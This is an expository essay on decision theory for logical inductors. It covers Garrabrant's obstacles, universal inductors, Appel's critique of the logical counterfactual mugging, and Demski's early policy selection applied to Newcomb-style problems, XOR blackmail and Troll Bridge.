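All of these guarantees are asymptotic, meaning that the error eventually becomes as small as one likes, but they don't specify how long that takes. No computable formula could give a deadline for every theorem. Suppose a formula gave a day after which the price of any given theorem would stay within a given distance of $1. Anyone could then test whether a sentence was a theorem by looking for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence is a theorem, the search will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, Garrabrant and colleagues show that its price settles below $1, so it will eventually miss one of the formula's deadlines. This would be a general test for provability,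 which logicians have shown to be impossible.

The guarantees also concern long sequences of sentences. They describe how the prices of distant digits behave as the sequence goes on, but they don't constrain the price of the 10,000th digit on day 23. Omega's offer is about one digit, and the agent has to choose its policy on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues present the algorithm as a theoretical ideal that isn't meant for practical use.

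### Actions the agent never takes

An inductor only supplies beliefs, so an agent still needs a way to make decisions with them. An obvious way is to estimate the expected utility given each action and take the action with the highest estimate. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant shows that this can go wrong even when the agent chooses only between 5 and 10 and its utility is a tenth of the number it picks. It should learn to take the 10, but with some logical inductors it ends up taking the 5 every time.

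The problem comes from conditional bets, which are called off if the condition is false. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets correctly that taking the 5 is worth ½, but absurdly that taking the 10 is worth almost nothing. The agent therefore takes the 5. The bets about the 10 are then void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. A commenter on the post suggested giving the other traders enough money to keep the probability of each action above some minimum. Sam Eisenstat, another researcher, replied that this wouldn't be enough. The rich trader only loses money if the agent sometimes actually takes the 10.

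Garrabrant therefore considers an agent that explores by taking any action that it thinks it will take with probability less than some small ε. This agent finds out what the 10 is worth and learns to take it, except in about a fraction ε of cases. But an agent that makes many decisions could do great harm by occasionally taking a bad action to see what happens.

Exploration can also teach the agent the wrong lesson, because exploring an action may have different effects from choosing it in the normal way. Garrabrant's example has this utility:

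U = (A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000

A is the number the agent takes, and P is the probability its own inductor assigns to it taking the 5. Ignoring small effects of exploration, an agent that always takes the 5 gets 0.105, and one that always takes the 10 gets 0.010. The agent should therefore make a habit of taking the 5.

However, the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore. If the agent usually takes the 5, P is still close to 1 when it explores the 10, so it gets 0.110. If it usually takes the 10, P is still close to 0 when it explores the 5, so it gets 0.005. In both cases, the 10 appears to be worth 0.005 more than the 5. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 every time and gets less than a tenth of what it could have had.

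These problems also affect an agent that uses an inductor to choose whole policies. If the agent never adopts a certain policy, bets about what that policy would achieve are always void, so traders can price them absurdly without losing money. If it adopts policies at random to learn what they achieve, a predictor may not foresee which one it adopts.

### The hidden bit

Garrabrant then gives the agent a predictor powerful enough to foresee its exploration. This alone would solve the previous problem. Exploring the 5 would earn 0.105, exploring the 10 would earn 0.010, and the agent would learn to take the 5. But Garrabrant also adds the bit b described earlier, which the agent knows and the predictor doesn't.

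Each day n has its own bit, bₙ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The axioms of arithmetic don't settle it, and it is independent of all the other bits. The agent's inductor, P, has access to bₙ by day n, and even traders that can look up the bit must be unable to exploit P's prices. The predictor uses a different inductor, Q, which is much more powerful but receives the bits late. By day n, Q has received only the bits bᵢ for which f(i) is less than n, where f is some fast-growing function, so it still gives bₙ a probability of ½. The predictor also knows exactly what the agent would do if it were fed either value of the bit.

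The agent again takes 5 or 10, and its utility is:

Uₙ = (Aₙ + bₙ × 100 × Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 | bₙ = 0)) / 1000

The second term is the reward for a bit of 1. It grows with the probability that Q gives to the agent's taking the 5 on a 0. There are four possible policies:

| Action if the bit is 0 | Action if the bit is 1 | Utility if the bit is 0 | Utility if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
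| 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.0550 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

The policy in the top row is the best, but an agent that already knows the bit prefers the 10 either way. If the bit is 0, taking the 10 is worth 0.005 more than taking the 5. If the bit is 1 and the predictor's probability is q, taking the 5 is worth (5 + 100q)/1000 and taking the 10 is worth (10 + 100q)/1000, so the difference is again 0.005 for any q.

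Exploration only confirms this, because the agent loses 0.005 each time it tries the 5. It learns to almost always take the 10, and its average utility is about 0.010, roughly a sixth of the best policy's.

The agent does badly because it acts on what it knows about the bit, not because it has a false belief. It is right about the bit and about what each action would earn it, and the predictor is right about the agent.

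The bits in this example are random rather than mathematical facts, so Garrabrant can say exactly what the predictor computes without supposing that arithmetic is different. But the agent's inductor receives the bits through its deductive process, just as it receives theorems, and has no separate way of handling them.

A Bayesian agent forms all its beliefs by conditioning a prior on evidence, so it could go back to that prior and choose the policy in the top row. A logical inductor doesn't form its beliefs this way. Garrabrant adds that universal inductors, an earlier attempt to supply such a prior, do not work for this purpose.

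### Conditioning compared with setting new prices

Take a Bayesian who gives a probability of 40% to dark clouds tomorrow morning and 30% to dark clouds followed by rain. If they see dark clouds, their probability of rain becomes:

P(rain | clouds) = P(rain and clouds) / P(clouds) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%

Both numbers on the right come from the prior, so the Bayesian can work out today what they would believe after seeing clouds and after seeing a clear sky. After looking at the sky, they can still go back to the prior and compare policies for both cases. They can also set aside one observation by conditioning the prior on all the others.

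A logical inductor gets tomorrow's prices by finding a new fixed point for a different group of traders, not by conditioning today's prices on the new theorems. The new group includes one more trader, and some of the others may have used up their budgets. The new trader may have a method for spotting patterns that none of the others had, and this can change the prices of many sentences even if they are unrelated to any new theorem. The prices from day 10 and a list of the theorems published since then are therefore not enough to work out the prices on day 1,000.

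An inductor trusts its future beliefs, which makes it look more like a Bayesian than this suggests. A Bayesian's current probability is the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. In the example, if the chance of rain after a clear sky is 10%, the average is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 10% = 36%, which is the chance of rain today. For an inductor, this holds only in the long run. An average also isn't enough to choose a policy, because the agent needs to know what follows in each case separately.

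An agent could try to condition its early prices anyway. Garrabrant and colleagues define conditional probability for an inductor by the usual formula, but an early inductor may not yet have learned that "φ and ψ" can't be more probable than ψ. In their example, an inductor on day 17 assigns 12% to "φ and ψ" and 1% to ψ, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200%. They cap such results at 100%, but the capped value still isn't a sensible belief.

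Their algorithm also assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences each day and gives all the others probability 0. A sentence and its negation can therefore both have probability 0 if the algorithm hasn't yet considered them. The formula for conditional probability would then divide by zero, so Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional probability to 1 by convention. If an agent goes back to its day-10 probabilities and supposes something it first thought about on day 1,000, it may be certain of everything, including both that it pays and that it refuses.

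An inductor's early prices can be almost anything. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Their example sets every price to zero on day 23. A trader can place only a limited order on any one day, so it can win only a limited amount from this mistake, and the criterion forbids only unlimited gains.

This is a strength for an agent that only wants to learn mathematics, because the inductor recovers from any number of early mistakes. But an updateless agent that chose its policy using bad prices on day 23 would still be following that policy long after the prices had recovered. The criterion doesn't rule out bad prices on any particular day.

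Even if nobody deliberately ruins an inductor's early prices, they depend on the arbitrary order in which its traders are listed. In the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues describe, only the first 23 traders on the list have any influence on the prices on day 23, and those near the top have the most weight. A different order would give a different logical inductor with different early prices, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer one to the other as a prior.

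Logical inductors behave well under conditioning in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a sentence ψ every day produces a logical inductor for the original axioms with ψ added. One could therefore start with an inductor that assumes no arithmetic, condition it on the Peano axioms, and get an inductor for arithmetic. This is the closest that logical induction comes to having a prior. But the result is asymptotic, so it doesn't guarantee that the conditional prices are reasonable on any particular day.

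It also doesn't help when ψ is false and the axioms can prove it. In the logical counterfactual mugging, the 10,000th digit is even, and the agent needs to know what would follow if it were odd. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a similar case, Fermat's last theorem. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say that if the theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves that were not modular. After the proof in 1994, any conclusion follows logically from the theorem's being false. They think an inductor may well have reasonable beliefs about such questions before the proof arrives, but have no guarantee that it does.

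The agent also can't set aside one theorem and keep the rest, as a Bayesian could with the clouds. If it forgets that the 10,000th digit is an 8 but remembers arithmetic, it can calculate the digit again. It would have to go back to its beliefs from a day before it knew the digit, and so give up everything else it had learned since. That day has to be early enough that the digit is still open and late enough that the agent can judge policies well. No computable formula gives the time a theorem's price takes to settle, so the agent can't in general work out whether any day meets both conditions.

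## Recovering a prior by conditioning, and the trouble with impossible worlds

An agent could keep its prior if it learned mathematics only by conditioning, as the Bayesian learned about the clouds. Garrabrant proposed an inductor that works this way, called a universal inductor, soon after he and his colleagues published logical induction. It assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s, and its own list of theorems stays empty. Conditioning it on the theorems of arithmetic, or of any other consistent theory, turns it into an inductor for that theory.

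### Learning a theory by conditioning

A universal inductor is a sequence of probability distributions P₁, P₂, … over infinite bit strings, one for each day. Garrabrant requires that a program can compute the probability Pₙ gives to any finite initial string of bits. He also requires that the probabilities of statements about the bits, such as "bit 3 is 1 or bit 8 is 0", meet the logical induction criterion when the inductor is given no theorems.

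To use this for arithmetic, one lets each bit stand for a sentence, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Say bit 1 stands for "the 10,000th digit of pi is even", bit 2 stands for "the 10,000th digit of pi is odd", and the inductor gives the openings 00, 01, 10 and 11 a probability of ¼ each. It doesn't yet know that the two sentences exclude each other. The theorem that exactly one of them is true rules out 00 and 11, so:

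P(even | exactly one is true) = ¼ / (¼ + ¼) = ½

The agent still has the four original probabilities, so it can set this theorem aside and condition on others instead, which it couldn't do with an ordinary inductor's prices. The conditional probabilities are also coherent on every day because each Pₙ is a probability distribution, unlike an ordinary inductor's early prices. For example, two bits are never more likely to both be 1 than either is on its own.

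The daily distributions converge to a limit, P∞, which gives every finite opening a positive probability. P∞ looks very much like the prior that updateless choice needs.

Someone still has to choose which universal inductor to use, and the definition gives little help. For any distribution over strings and any finite set of prefixes, some universal inductor has a limit arbitrarily close to that distribution on those prefixes. Two universal inductors can therefore disagree widely about the same few bits, even in the limit, until someone conditions them on theorems. Garrabrant left open whether their limits must always stay within some constant factor of each other.

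### A failed updateless agent

Garrabrant then tried to build an updateless agent from a universal inductor, and presented the result as a failure. On day n the agent has a utility Uₙ that depends on finitely many bits. In the simplest case, Uₙ is one of the bits.

The agent has two parts. A theorem prover outputs a batch of mathematical facts. A policy chooser, which doesn't look at that batch, picks a rule that assigns an action, 0 or 1, to every batch the prover might output. For each policy π, it takes the strings in which the chooser outputs π and works out the expected utility over them:

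policy = argmax over π of E[ Uₙ | the chooser outputs π ]

The agent computes the expectation using Pₙ, then looks up the prover's actual batch in the policy and takes the action listed there. This is UDT 1.1 with theorems in the role of observations. In the logical counterfactual mugging, under one policy the agent pays when the batch contains "the digit is even", and under another it refuses. The agent chooses the first if Pₙ still gives a fair chance to the digit being odd.

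Once the inductor is powerful enough, it no longer does. Suppose some of the bits spell out the digits of pi in binary. A short program can print all of them, so their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints them, is low. A string that follows pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer program, which also has to specify where the change comes. The limit P∞ weights strings with short programs heavily enough to give the infinite expansion of pi some positive probability, c.

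This eventually makes its predictions nearly certain. The probability of the first n digits can only fall as n grows, and it converges to c. Suppose c is 0.00100 and the first million digits together have probability 0.00101. Once the inductor has seen those digits, the probability it assigns to all the remaining digits matching pi is 0.00100/0.00101, or about 99%.

The prior contains the distant digits of pi even though nobody gave it the axioms of arithmetic, so an agent that goes back to it and "forgets" arithmetic still finds them there. Garrabrant's explanation was that a universal inductor represents uncertainty about which theory is true, whereas the mugging needs uncertainty about what a computation will output.

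His agent can be updateless about the theory. If Omega's coin were a sentence that the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute, both answers would be consistent with everything the agent could ever calculate, so the prior could allow both. But if the coin is a digit of pi, calculation leaves only one possible answer.

A commenter defended the earlier work on complete theories as a useful analogy, because asking what an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever halts would output is a little like asking what a very long computation will output. But the commenter agreed that it was time to move on. An agent could also use the universal inductor's distribution from an early day, before the inductor has learned the pattern in pi, but the agent must then again decide which day is early enough.

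### Winning both ways

Alex Appel, a researcher who posts as Diffractor, asked whether this was a failure at all. In his example, the agent uses the limit of a universal inductor and has already seen a long run of pi's binary digits. Omega picks a much more distant digit. If it is 0, Omega asks for $1. If it is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided that the agent's policy is to pay on being told that the digit is 0. Let p be the agent's probability that the digit is 1. Then:

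Value of a policy of paying = 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 dollars

An agent that knows nothing about the digit sets p to ½ and values paying at 50 cents. But this agent has seen enough of pi to predict the digit. If the digit is 1, p is nearly 1 and paying is worth almost $2, so the agent adopts the policy of paying, knowing it will almost certainly never have to pay. If the digit is 0, p is nearly 0 and paying is worth almost −$1, so it adopts the policy of refusing. It collects the prize whenever there is one and never hands over a dollar. Over many digits it would average $1 a game, twice as much as an agent that always pays.

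Wei Dai made a similar claim in 2009, that "you win both ways", for his agent that acts on its own calculation. Nesov's reply to Dai has less force against Appel's agent because, when the prize is real, its policy is to pay if told "0". This works because the agent chooses the policy while still knowing the true digit, and Omega takes the policy as it stands.

One commenter thought that Appel had changed the subject, because the mugging is about questions the agent can't answer in advance. If no efficient method can predict the digit, a logical inductor won't predict it either. This objection is right for an agent with limited time. Appel's agent uses P∞, which no computer reaches in any finite number of days, so his example doesn't show that a bounded agent can win both ways when it fixes its policy early. His example does describe an agent that already knows the digit when it chooses. In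 the terms of Slepnev's workshop notes, this agent is "smart" and has no reason to choose as if it were "stupid".

### Why Omega cannot change just one digit

Appel then considered an Omega that also alters the agent's calculations. In the imagined case where the digit is 0, the agent would calculate 0 too, and could not notice that anything was wrong. Nesov had this in mind when he had Omega replace one test in the agent's program.

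That replacement is easy when the program has a single routine for calculating digits of pi, but an inductor's probabilities come from many traders, which eventually include every efficient strategy. Some traders calculate the digit by well-known methods and others by methods no mathematician has discovered. Some estimate it by random sampling, or work on encrypted numbers without ever decrypting them, which makes it hard to tell from their code what they are calculating. Some check their own working and return an error if anyone has altered it. A group of traders could even push the price of an obscure sentence to a value that encodes digits of pi, for other traders to read.

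If Omega changes the digit in one place, the rest of the market contradicts it. To stay consistent, Omega must also change those other results, then whatever depends on them, until it has changed all of mathematics. Appel compares this to asking what an algorithm would output if matrices had no singular-value decomposition (a standard way of factoring a matrix). That question has no sensible answer because the algorithm itself relies on the decomposition.

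Nesov had expected a distant digit of pi to be easier to change than the evenness of 0, because so little else depends on it. That seems correct for a person, or for a program with one pi routine, but Appel's argument shows that it fails for an inductor that has calculated the digit in many different ways. The argument is weaker early on, when none of the inductor's traders can calculate the digit, because Omega has no calculation to alter and the digit is still an open question. The difficulty arises later, when the agent has done the calculation and Omega wants to know what the agent would have done if the result had been different.

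### Two inductors that Omega treats differently

Omega could settle for changing only the most obvious calculations of the digit and seeing what the agent does. Appel imagines two inductors, A and B, that face such an Omega when the digit is really 1. Most of A's money is with traders whose calculations Omega fails to recognise, while most of B's is with traders whose calculations it finds and alters.

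In Omega's altered world, A remains confident that the digit is 1. When asked for money because the digit is 0, A concludes that it must be inside Omega's prediction and pays. B now believes that the digit is 0, so it thinks paying would just cost it a dollar and refuses. So in reality A gets the prize and B gets nothing, even though both had the same correct belief about the digit and acted the same way.

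Appel concludes that the problem is unfair. A fair test of a decision theory rewards agents for what they do, or at least for what they would do in situations they could meet. An Omega that paid only agents written in a certain programming language would not be testing decisions. Appel thinks the mugging is closer to this than it appears, because Omega rewards a "ritual of cognition". He also objects that Omega tampers with the agent's prior. If somebody simulates a version of you that is convinced the moon is about to hit the earth, you probably can't control what that version does.

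A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* made a similar complaint in 2012 about the proposal that Omega use the shortest proof. If the digit has a very short proof, and the agent can't arrange for an even shorter proof that it would pay, the commenter saw no reason to penalise the agent. The reply was that a digit may be useful as a coin only if its value is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. If Omega used "1 ≠ 1" as its coin, no agent would have bound itself beforehand, because every agent would already have known the answer. This reply seems right, and it rules out many of the most absurd cases, but it doesn't help with A and B, because their digit can be as hard to prove as one likes, provided they have calculated it by the time Omega asks.

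Appel sometimes makes the stronger claim that counterlogicals don't exist. That may go too far, because an agent that knows its own program and enough about its surroundings has the same difficulty with ordinary choices. Its program will output exactly one action, and which one is a mathematical fact. To compare tea with coffee, the agent has to suppose that it picks each of them, and one of those suppositions is false in the same way as the supposition that the 10,000th digit is odd. If false mathematical suppositions never made sense, the agent could not weigh its options. Appel's traders show only that one particular supposition, about a digit the agent has calculated in many ways, has no single correct reading.

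*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* is more hopeful about the general problem. It treats the problem as mostly settled apart from some mathematics, and proposes research with "a high chance of basically solving" it, including the logical cases. But much of the formal work was still to be done.

### What the early agent would still want

Even if Appel is right that the problem is unfair, an AI that can't yet calculate the digit may still have to face it. Slepnev argued that such an AI, when writing the successor that will meet Omega, would write one that pays. Objecting that the problem is unfair doesn't free the AI from choosing a successor, and some successors will earn more than others.

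Which successors earn more depends on how Omega predicts. With Appel's stakes and a probability of ½ for each value of the digit, the AI can compare three successors: one that pays whenever Omega asks, one that never pays, and one that checks the digit and pays only if its own calculation contradicts Omega, which is how A won its prize.

| How Omega predicts | Pays whenever asked | Pays only if Omega's message is false | Never pays |
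|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a false message to an unaltered copy of the agent | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Alters every calculation of the digit in the copy | $0.50 | $0 | $0 |
| Forecasts from what the agent does when the digit really is 0 | $0.50 | $0 | $0 |

The checking successor does best against an Omega that relies on false messages, because it can tell a simulation from reality. It earns nothing against the other two. If the AI assigns probability r to facing the first kind of Omega, the checking successor is worth r dollars, so r must be above ½ for it to beat the successor that simply pays.

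The paying successor earns the same in every row because its answer doesn't depend on what it believes about the digit. It will pay whether Omega alters its calculations thoroughly, badly or not at all. If the makers of A and B had bound them to pay whenever asked, Omega would have rewarded both. The unfairness that Appel found therefore affects agents that consult their own calculations before answering, and an agent can avoid it by binding itself early.

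Appel accepts that an agent can often deal with these problems by modifying itself or choosing a policy in advance. He doubts that this is a principled solution and points out that it depends on timing. Omega might reason that if the digit had been 0, the agent would have learned this before the game and bound itself to refuse. If the digit is really 1, the agent then gets nothing, whatever it has bound itself to do in reality. Binding works only if the agent does it before learning the digit, both in reality and in the case Omega imagines.

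The argument for paying is limited because an agent that has always known the digit has no ignorant earlier self that would have favored paying. Appel would go further and have an agent, before it picks a policy, use every mathematical fact that Omega's imagined case leaves unchanged. In his view, the agent in these problems is trying to control a computation that the predictor runs, and it doesn't have to care about impossible worlds.

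### A predictor that alters nothing

Another commenter answered Appel with a version of the mugging in which Omega never runs an altered copy of anyone. At first, nobody has enough computing power to learn anything about whether a certain digit of pi is odd or even. Later, everybody can calculate it. At the early stage, Omega states its probability, q, that the agent will later pay $1, given that the digit is odd. Later, if the digit is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability q. If it is odd, the agent chooses whether to pay Omega $1.

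Omega's forecast is an ordinary conditional probability, made while both answers are open:

q = P(the digit is odd and the agent pays) / P(the digit is odd)

If the digit is even, the forecast was about something impossible, but Omega didn't know that, so it didn't have to pretend anything. Omega could also have an ordinary motive. Like Bob in the card game, it could lose money when its forecasts are poor.

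If Omega forecasts well, an agent that reliably pays when the digit is odd can expect ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50. An agent that refuses gets nothing, because Omega predicts the refusal. The checking trick fails here too. When the digit is odd, the agent's calculation agrees with the request, so the agent keeps its dollar, and Omega predicts this. Omega would treat A and B the same if they acted the same on odd digits, however they had calculated the digits.

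The forecast doesn't have to be nearly perfect either. Suppose Omega gives a paying agent a higher q than a refusing one, and call the difference d. On average, paying then gains ½ × 10 × d dollars and costs 50 cents, so it is the better policy whenever d is more than 0.1. If Omega gave payers 60% and refusers 40%, paying would come out 50 cents ahead on average.

This version answers Appel's objection that the problem is unfair, though an agent that has calculated that the digit is odd still loses a dollar by paying and gets nothing back. The argument for paying rests on the agent's earlier position, when it knew as little about the digit as Omega did and had to judge its policies by whatever beliefs it had then.

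## Choosing a policy early and letting it think later

An agent with a logical inductor can recover its earlier beliefs by rerunning the inductor for less time. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposed that the agent choose its policy using those early beliefs, then let the policy use whatever the inductor computes later. This method, early policy selection, addresses both obstacles Garrabrant had described that year: the actions an agent never tries and the hidden bit.

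### The algorithm

The agent faces a sequence of decision problems and can run its inductor for n steps on problem n, where a step is one day of the inductor. A function f, which grows much more slowly than n, fixes how far the inductor runs before the agent chooses a policy. Demski's example of such a function is the logarithm. On problem n, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the inductor for m = f(n) steps, which gives it the early beliefs Pₘ.
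2. It uses Pₘ to score a finite list of policies. Each policy is a program that takes the later beliefs Pₙ as input and returns an action.
3. It picks the policy with the highest score or, occasionally, a random one.
4. It runs the inductor on to step n, gives Pₙ to the policy, and takes the action that the policy returns.

The score is an ordinary conditional expectation:

score of p = Eₘ[ U(x) | f(x) = m and the policy for problem x is p ]

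U(x) is the agent's utility in problem x. The formula uses x instead of n because n may be so large that the early inductor hasn't yet assigned a probability to any sentence that mentions it. If f is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, m is 20 for every problem from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151, so the early inductor estimates how well a policy would do on some problem in that range. The agent should lose little utility this way, because the policy can look up beliefs about the actual n when it runs.

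The method resembles UDT 1.1, with Pₙ as the observation. But UDT 1.1 has to search through every possible table of observations and actions, while here a short program can choose an action for every Pₙ the agent might end up with. For example, the program could take whichever action Pₙ rates highest. Demski expects most useful policies to be about this simple, with the hard reasoning done in computing Pₙ.

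The random choices in step 3 make the agent sometimes try policies it rates poorly, so it can correct ratings that are too low. It therefore learns to take the 10 in Garrabrant's choice between 5 and 10.

These choices need to look random only to the early inductor. Take a sentence stating that its own price at step f(n) is below 1 cent. If the price were usually well above 1 cent, the sentence would usually be false and traders would sell it. If the price were usually well below 1 cent, the sentence would usually be true and traders would buy it. The price therefore stays near 1 cent, and the sentence is true about one time in a hundred. The agent can explore whenever the sentence is true. Anyone who runs the inductor past step f(n) can look up the price and see whether the agent is exploring.

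In Garrabrant's example, an agent learned a bad habit because its inductor couldn't predict when the agent would explore. Here Pₙ can predict this, so trying a policy should have much the same effects as adopting it. Demski offers this as an intuition, without proof.

The list of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but it can't grow too fast. Suppose it contains 1,000 policies that are all worth $0, and the early estimates are wrong by up to $1 in either direction. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, which will probably be close to $1, and gets $0. A trader can correct this by betting that all the policies near the top are overpriced, but it needs enough time to find them. Demski thinks some rate of growth would allow this, but didn't calculate one.

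### The mugging with a million steps

Suppose n is 1,048,576, or 2²⁰, and Omega uses a digit of pi that the inductor needs 1,000 steps to calculate. The digit is even, so Omega will ask for $10. What the agent does depends on f:

| f(n) | Steps before the agent chooses | Early probability that the digit is odd | Value of paying | Chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | 20 | ½ | $45 | Pay |
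| √n | 1,024 | 0 | −$10 | Refuse |
| n/2 | 524,288 | 0 | −$10 | Refuse |

In the logarithm example, the agent calculates the digit long before Omega asks for the money, and it pays anyway because its policy is to pay. The same policy still lets the agent look up the digit to win a straight bet on its parity, and Slepnev wanted an agent that could do both.

The agent that uses √n refuses because it ran its inductor 24 steps too long. To prevent this, its designer would have had to know roughly how hard the digit was to compute.

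The first row also assumes that the inductor can understand Omega's offer within 20 steps, which is optimistic because early prices can be very inaccurate. Demski's result is about the long run. The agent converges to paying as long as the digits are too hard to calculate in f(n) steps, so the digits have to keep getting harder as n grows. If Omega used the same 1,000-step digit in every problem, even the agent with f(n) = log₂ n would calculate it in time once n reached 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and would then refuse to pay.

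A designer who wants the agent to pay for easier digits can choose a slower-growing f, but the agent will then take longer to reach sensible policies. Demski considers this a real trade-off, because an agent that pays for easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide at once what to do about them. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise a mugging.

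### An earlier approach based on averages

Earlier in 2017, Demski had tried to get the agent to pay without using early beliefs. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, the agent has a finite set of strategies and works out what each would have earned on average over the problems so far. It switches to another strategy only when that strategy's average is ahead of the current one's by more than some small margin ε.

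Demski proved that this agent's average utility ends up within ε of the best strategy's, provided that every strategy's average converges and that early mistakes eventually stop mattering. Once the averages have nearly stopped changing, no strategy can pull ahead by ε again, so the agent stops switching.

If Omega works through consecutive digits of pi, always paying earns about $45 a game and never paying earns nothing, so the agent learns to pay even if it can calculate every digit immediately. One commenter described the averaging as adding artificial uncertainty about mathematics. Demski preferred to say that the agent acts as if it didn't know which problem in the sequence it was facing.

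The result depends on the sequence. If it contains only the even digits, always paying loses an average of $10 per game, so the agent learns to refuse, even though any single game looks the same as before. Slepnev's appeal to many Omegas in Dai's bargaining problem had a similar weakness. Demski compares the sequence to a prior, since both determine which possibilities the agent prepares for, but knew of no general rule for choosing one.

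The agent also has to know what it would have earned with strategies it didn't use. Demski assumed that a trusted set of axioms provides this information, which leaves the problem of untaken actions unsolved. Because the agent looks only at long-run averages, it also ignores any single early decision whose effects last forever.

Early policy selection doesn't need those axioms, because the agent learns about other policies by occasionally trying them. Demski also counted it as an advantage that the new method doesn't depend on an arbitrary sequence of problems. This seems only partly right, because an inductor that sees only even digits will learn the pattern, and its early beliefs will then assign almost no probability to an odd digit. The agent will refuse to pay, as the averaging agent does.

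### When the agent can simulate its predictor

Early selection also helps in a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original, a predictor offers the agent a closed box and a clear box containing $1,000. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem from a 2011 LessWrong post, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. It can run the predictor's program to see whether the closed box is full, and either way, taking both boxes earns it $1,000 more. But the predictor understands the agent well enough to expect this, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000.

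*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses an agent that acts on proofs. The agent's formal system proves that taking only the closed box earns $0, and doesn't prove that it earns $1,000,000. Taking both boxes here is hard to recommend, because the agent reliably ends up with an empty closed box. One could still defend the choice, because the agent can't be sure that the predictor's own proof system is consistent.

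In Demski's version, the predictor runs a logical inductor for g(n) steps, where g(n) is less than n. Say n is 1,048,576 again, g(n) is 1,024 and f(n) is 20. The agent chooses its policy at step 20, before it can work out what the predictor will do. The predictor can reproduce those 20 steps and respond to the policy it finds, so the agent's best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind even after it has seen that the closed box is full. If f(n) were larger than g(n), the agent would already know what was in the closed box when it chose its policy, and would take both boxes.

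The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that box, the agent does best by taking only that box slightly more than 95% of the time. At 96%, it averages $1,000,040. If the amount in the box is instead proportional to the predictor's confidence, each percentage point increase in how often the agent leaves the clear box gains it $10,000 and loses it $10, so the agent should always leave the clear box.

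Demski also describes an agent whose creator wants flowers planted. The creator examines the agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant them. The agent dislikes planting but prefers it to never existing. Early selection gives the right answer if the agent chooses its policy before it has worked out that it exists. This fails if the designer starts the inductor with facts about the agent or with sensory data, because a shorter run removes only what the agent has calculated, not what it was given.

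### XOR blackmail

*Termite dilemma*, a LessWrong article, describes a problem in which seeking good news costs money. An honest predictor writes to a building's owner that exactly one of two things is true: the owner will pay the predictor $1,000, or the building already has termites, which will cost the owner $1,000,000. The problem is called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two".

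An evidential decision theorist who gets the letter pays, because paying is a sign that there are no termites. But the predictor can send a paying owner the letter only when the building has no termites, and can send a refusing owner the letter only when it does. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. The average costs are:

Pay on getting the letter: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Refuse on getting the letter: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

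Paying does nothing about the termites, so the owner should refuse. Demski's agent also learns to refuse, although it scores policies by conditional expectation, as an evidential decision theorist would. It compares the two policies before the letter arrives, when neither policy is evidence of termites.

In Demski's version for an inductor, the predictor runs a copy of the agent that has received the letter, whether or not it sends the letter to the real agent. This lets the predictor see how the agent would respond before it decides whether the letter would be true.

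*Operationalizing FDT* gives a harder version. Early in life, before it has thought about being updateless, an agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. If the agent finds this proof before step f(n), its early beliefs imply that it won't die soon if it burns the money. Early selection would then favor burning the money, even if the fire has no effect on the agent's survival.

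That post tries to make functional decision theory (FDT) more precise. An FDT agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output, so it has to work out which mathematical facts depend on that output. The post suggests that the agent could do this by going back to an earlier step of a logical inductor. But an agent using this version of FDT still refuses to pay in the logical counterfactual mugging unless it also has a separate commitment to being updateless about mathematics.

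Demski concludes from these problems that an agent's early beliefs can help it judge what would have happened if it had acted differently. Someone who designs a decision problem can swap in different agents and see how each does. An agent inside the problem can't do this, but its early beliefs allow a similar comparison because it doesn't yet know what it will do. In Demski's view, no single stage gives the correct answer. An inductor that has run for 20 steps assesses the same problem differently from one that has run for a million, and some stages give more sensible comparisons than others.

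### Troll Bridge

Early policy selection fails on a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent can cross a bridge or stay. Staying is worth 5 and crossing safely is worth 10. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and crossing is then worth 0. For Demski's agent, the bad reason is exploration. An agent that crosses whenever it isn't exploring therefore gets 10 on every round except the rare ones when it explores.

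The agent nevertheless ends up refusing to cross. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems such as Peano arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "if the agent crosses, it gets 0", for all sufficiently large n. Demski's proof sketch runs as follows:

1. Suppose the inductor has found a proof of the statement by step f(n).
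2. Its early beliefs then value crossing at 0 and staying at 5, so the best policy is to stay.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0, as the statement predicts.
5. So if the statement has a proof, it is true. The agent can prove this much by examining its own program.
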